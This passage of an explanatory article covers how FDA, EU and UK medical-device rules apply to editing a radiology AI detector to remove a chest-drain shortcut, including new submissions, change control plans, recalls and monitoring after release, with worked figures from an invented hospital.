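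The company could therefore have planned this edit, but only if it had thought of drains before the detector went on sale. Radiology researchers have known about the drain shortcut since 2019, so a company developing a new pneumothorax detector has little excuse for overlooking it. A plan to remove "any shortcut found later" would probably be too vague, because nobody can specify the images, the direction or the test for an unidentified cue.

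A plan can't authorise an edit retroactively either. If the original submission contained no plan, the company needs a new 510(k) for the first edit. That submission can include a plan for later updates, such as re-estimating the direction when a hospital buys new scanners. All planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. Subtracting the drain direction meets this requirement because the model still detects pneumothorax in the same patients.

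### The FDA's draft advice on bias and confounding

The FDA gives its most detailed advice on shortcuts in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published on 7 January 2025. The document was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA's page for it is marked "Not for implementation".

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put completion of the guidance on the "B-list", for documents that the agency would publish if resources allowed. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved the guidance to its top priorities for the next twelve months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

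The draft is not binding, and the final version may differ. The draft still shows what FDA reviewers are likely to ask about, because the agency based it partly on its experience reviewing AI devices.

The agency uses "AI bias" to mean a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results, which covers many of the shortcuts described above. It warns that models can learn image features that are unique to certain scanners, patient groups or clinical sites and have little to do with the patient's condition. Its two examples of confounding in image recognition are diseased cases that all come from the same instrument and pictures of melanomas that include a ruler. It adds that such a correlation is particularly hard to notice if the validation data contains it too.

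The FDA makes several recommendations that would help to expose a shortcut:

- Test data should generally come from clinical sites that did not supply development data, and developers should have no access to it. At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.
- Companies should report how the data represents the intended patients, including disease severity, other illnesses, imaging equipment and the place where staff took the image.
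- Performance results should cover subgroups defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors".

The list of subgroups doesn't name chest drains. A company that knows its detector relies on them would find it hard to deny that they are a relevant confounding factor, but this is an inference from the general wording.

### Evidence for the edited detector

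The table applies the draft's recommendations to the drain edit. The left column summarises what the FDA recommends, and the right column contains inferences.

| Recommendation | Likely meaning for the drain edit |
| --- | --- |
| Keep test data away from developers, and don't adjust the model in response to test results | The images that revealed the problem, and those used to estimate the direction, can't serve as the final test |
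| Fix the study plan and success criteria in advance | Choose the minimum sensitivity without a drain before running the test |
| Judge the main result by its confidence interval | A good average from a few untreated patients is not enough |
| Evaluate the device and its comparator on the same patients | Run the old and edited detectors on the same X-rays |
| Describe the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent | State the layer, the direction, the method of estimating it, the clean average and any retraining |
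| Explain how thresholds were set and outputs calibrated | Justify the cut-off again, because the edit can shift the scores |
| Report differences between the tested and released versions | Test the exact edited version that hospitals will receive |

If the edit applies only to X-rays in which a second model detects a drain, that model is probably part of the submission too. The FDA recommends describing every model in a device and showing how the models' outputs combine.

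Under the draft, a company that makes no specific claim about a subgroup needs only a reasonable number of patients in it. To make a specific claim, such as "detects pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain", the company needs enough patients for a statistically significant result.

Suppose the true sensitivity without a drain is 90% after the edit, and the company wants to show that it exceeds 80%. With a two-sided 95% interval and an 80% chance of success, the approximate number of patients is

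*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 108

A random sample from the invented hospital would need about 5,400 X-rays to include that many untreated collapsed lungs. If the company searched archives for them instead, it would have to explain the selection.

Comparing the edited detector with the old one is also difficult because the old one benefits from the shortcut. Suppose the edited detector correctly classifies 90% of the images in each of the four groups. The table shows the results for the invented hospital's 1,000 test images.

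| | Old detector | Edited detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed collapsed lungs, untreated patients | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Missed collapsed lungs, patients with a drain | 2 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Overall sensitivity | 93% | 90% |
| False alarms | 8 of 800 | 80 of 800 |

The edited detector finds ten more untreated patients, but its overall sensitivity is lower and it raises ten times as many false alarms. Even if the company chose sensitivity in patients without a drain as its main measure, it would have to justify the false alarms, because wrongly moving 80 X-rays to the top of the list delays urgent cases.

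The detector's effect on radiologists may also need testing. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the FDA says the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the device. For more autonomous tools, the model's performance alone may matter more. A tool that only sorts the list falls in between, so the company would do well to ask the FDA through its Q-Submission programme, which the agency encourages companies to use early when they develop or validate a device with new methods.

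X-rays with the drain digitally erased can support the case but can't replace ordinary X-rays. The FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that reflect what the model will encounter in use, and asks for an explanation of how any synthetic data was made and why it is suitable. It also warns that explanations and visualisations can mislead users if the company hasn't validated them, so a heatmap whose highlighted area has moved from the drain to the lung would be weak evidence.

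The draft's recommendations on model description, validation and monitoring don't mention projection, sparse features or any other edit to a trained model's internals. They neither prohibit such edits nor offer an easier route for them. There also seems to be no public record of an authorised device that uses a model edited this way. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies may leave trade secrets out of the public summaries of their submissions.

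### Corrections and recalls in the United States

The new submission covers the edited detector, but the company also has to deal with the unedited copies that hospitals already use. Under US rules, a repair, modification or relabelling is a correction if the device stays where it is, and a removal if the device is taken away. The FDA calls either one a recall if the product violates the law in a way that would justify legal action. A software update can therefore be a recall even if no hospital sends anything back.

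A change that improves a device that already complies with the law is an enhancement. The company might argue that its edit is an enhancement because the detector still achieves the 93% sensitivity stated in its documentation. That argument is weaker if the documentation presents the detector as suitable for emergency patients, most of whom have no drain when they arrive. The figure would then mislead hospitals about how well the detector works for these patients.

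Under 21 CFR Part 806, a company must report a correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it if the correction is meant to reduce a risk to health. The drain edit has that purpose, so it is probably reportable. Part 803 separately requires reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

Reporting the correction doesn't replace the new 510(k). The FDA states that its 2017 guidance also applies during recalls and corrections, and that a correction may need a new 510(k) if it changes the device instead of restoring its original specifications. The company may therefore know about the fault for months before it can distribute the edited detector. In the meantime, it can warn hospitals that the detector often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and advise radiologists not to delay reading an X-ray just because the software hasn't flagged it.

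### The European Union

Two EU laws apply to a diagnostic AI model. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Neither law mentions edits to activations or features, so how they apply to the drain edit must be inferred from their general rules.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. A detector for a life-threatening condition might be in class IIb or III. For all these classes, a notified body (an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess devices) must certify the company's quality system and examine technical documentation.

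The company must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices it covers. If the device has its own certificate for its technical documentation, as class III devices do, the company also needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety and performance. The drain edit would then need approval, since its purpose is to change how the detector performs. The duty is less specific for a class IIa or IIb detector, and the company would have to agree with its notified body on whether the edit needs a review before release.

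The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems overlap with the FDA's draft advice, but they are legal requirements once they apply. Four of them matter most for a shortcut:

- Risk management must continue throughout the system's life, so finding the reliance on drains obliges the company to reassess the risk.
- Data governance includes examining data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, and taking measures to prevent and mitigate them. Training data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate.
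- The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life.
- A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a company shows that its product meets the law.

A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The drain edit does not change the intended purpose. It is less clear whether it affects compliance, because it is meant to improve accuracy for untreated patients. Since it may also reduce accuracy for others, a cautious company would treat an unplanned edit as substantial.

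The definition allows a company to plan for changes, much as a PCCP does in the United States. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act explicitly says that changes are not substantial modifications if the company determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. A company could try to include re-estimating the drain direction in that documentation.

The 2024 text of the AI Act applies the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly. A company planning an edit therefore has to check which amendments are in force on the day it releases the new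 version. The Medical Device Regulation's rules on changes apply in any case.

EU law uses "recall" more narrowly than the FDA does, to mean getting a device back from its users. Updating the detector in hospitals to reduce the risk of a serious incident is a field safety corrective action. The company must report the update to the authorities, normally before starting it, and send users a notice explaining the problem.

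Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who changes a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. A hospital's data scientists could subtract a direction from a purchased model in an afternoon, but the hospital might then be responsible for documenting, testing and monitoring the whole detector.

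### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. For a detector sold in Great Britain with a CE mark, the EU's rules on changes effectively determine whether the edited version can keep the mark.

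The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has no binding rule specifically for edits to a model's internals. In October 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope and based on risk and evidence, but the principles don't entitle a company to skip an approval. In October 2026, US and British regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

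Stricter rules for monitoring medical devices after release have applied in Great Britain since June 2025. Much as in the EU, the company would have to report the drain update to the MHRA as a field safety corrective action if the update is meant to reduce the risk of a serious incident.

### Monitoring after release

A detector can get worse without any change to its software. In the invented hospital, 90% of the patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. If doctors begin ordering X-rays earlier and the share falls to 60%, the unedited detector's overall sensitivity becomes

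0.6 × 98.9% + 0.4 × 40% = 75%

The figure was 93% before, and the detector is no worse on either group. An edited detector that finds 90% of collapsed lungs, with or without a drain, would stay at 90%.

However, the company estimated the drain direction from particular scanners and types of drain, and a new kind of scanner or drain may shift the activations differently. The projection would then remove the wrong direction from some images.

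In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends watching for changes in performance and their possible causes, such as shifts in the images, the patients, disease prevalence or how doctors use the device. A monitoring plan should also explain how the company will deploy corrections and inform users. For a 510(k), the agency generally doesn't require such a plan unless the rules for that type of device do. It can require one as a condition of approval for a PMA device, and may require one for a new device type through De Novo classification.

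EU law is stricter, because every manufacturer must have a plan for monitoring its devices after release, and manufacturers of class IIa devices or higher must also write periodic safety reports. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor whether those systems continue to meet the Act's requirements.

None of these rules requires a company to track chest drains. Overall sensitivity would have shown the fall from 93% to 75% but not its cause, so the company should record results separately for patients with and without a drain. This requires labeling which images show a drain, and radiologists would have to check a sample of any labels generated automatically.

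A decline in a model's sensitivity is difficult to detect early when few patients have the condition. If a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month, about 20 show an untreated collapsed lung. A measured sensitivity of 90% on 20 patients has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed for months. Combining results from ten similar hospitals reduces the margin to about 4 points, but can hide a problem at the one hospital that has changed its scanners.

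The company can get an earlier warning by monitoring the model's activations, which it can do without diagnoses. The software can record each image's coordinate along the drain direction before the projection removes it. If the average coordinate for patients without drains shifts after a hospital replaces a scanner, the encoder is responding differently to the new images, and the company should test the direction again. The edit may have stopped working even if the average is stable, because the drain's effect may have moved to other directions.

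If the test fails, the company needs to update the edit, and the same rules on changes apply. If an authorised plan covers re-estimating the direction, the company can release the update once the update meets the acceptance criteria. Otherwise, it has to decide again whether the change needs a new submission. In an August discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on monitoring after release. That paper would matter more for a model that writes radiology reports than for a detector that only returns a score.
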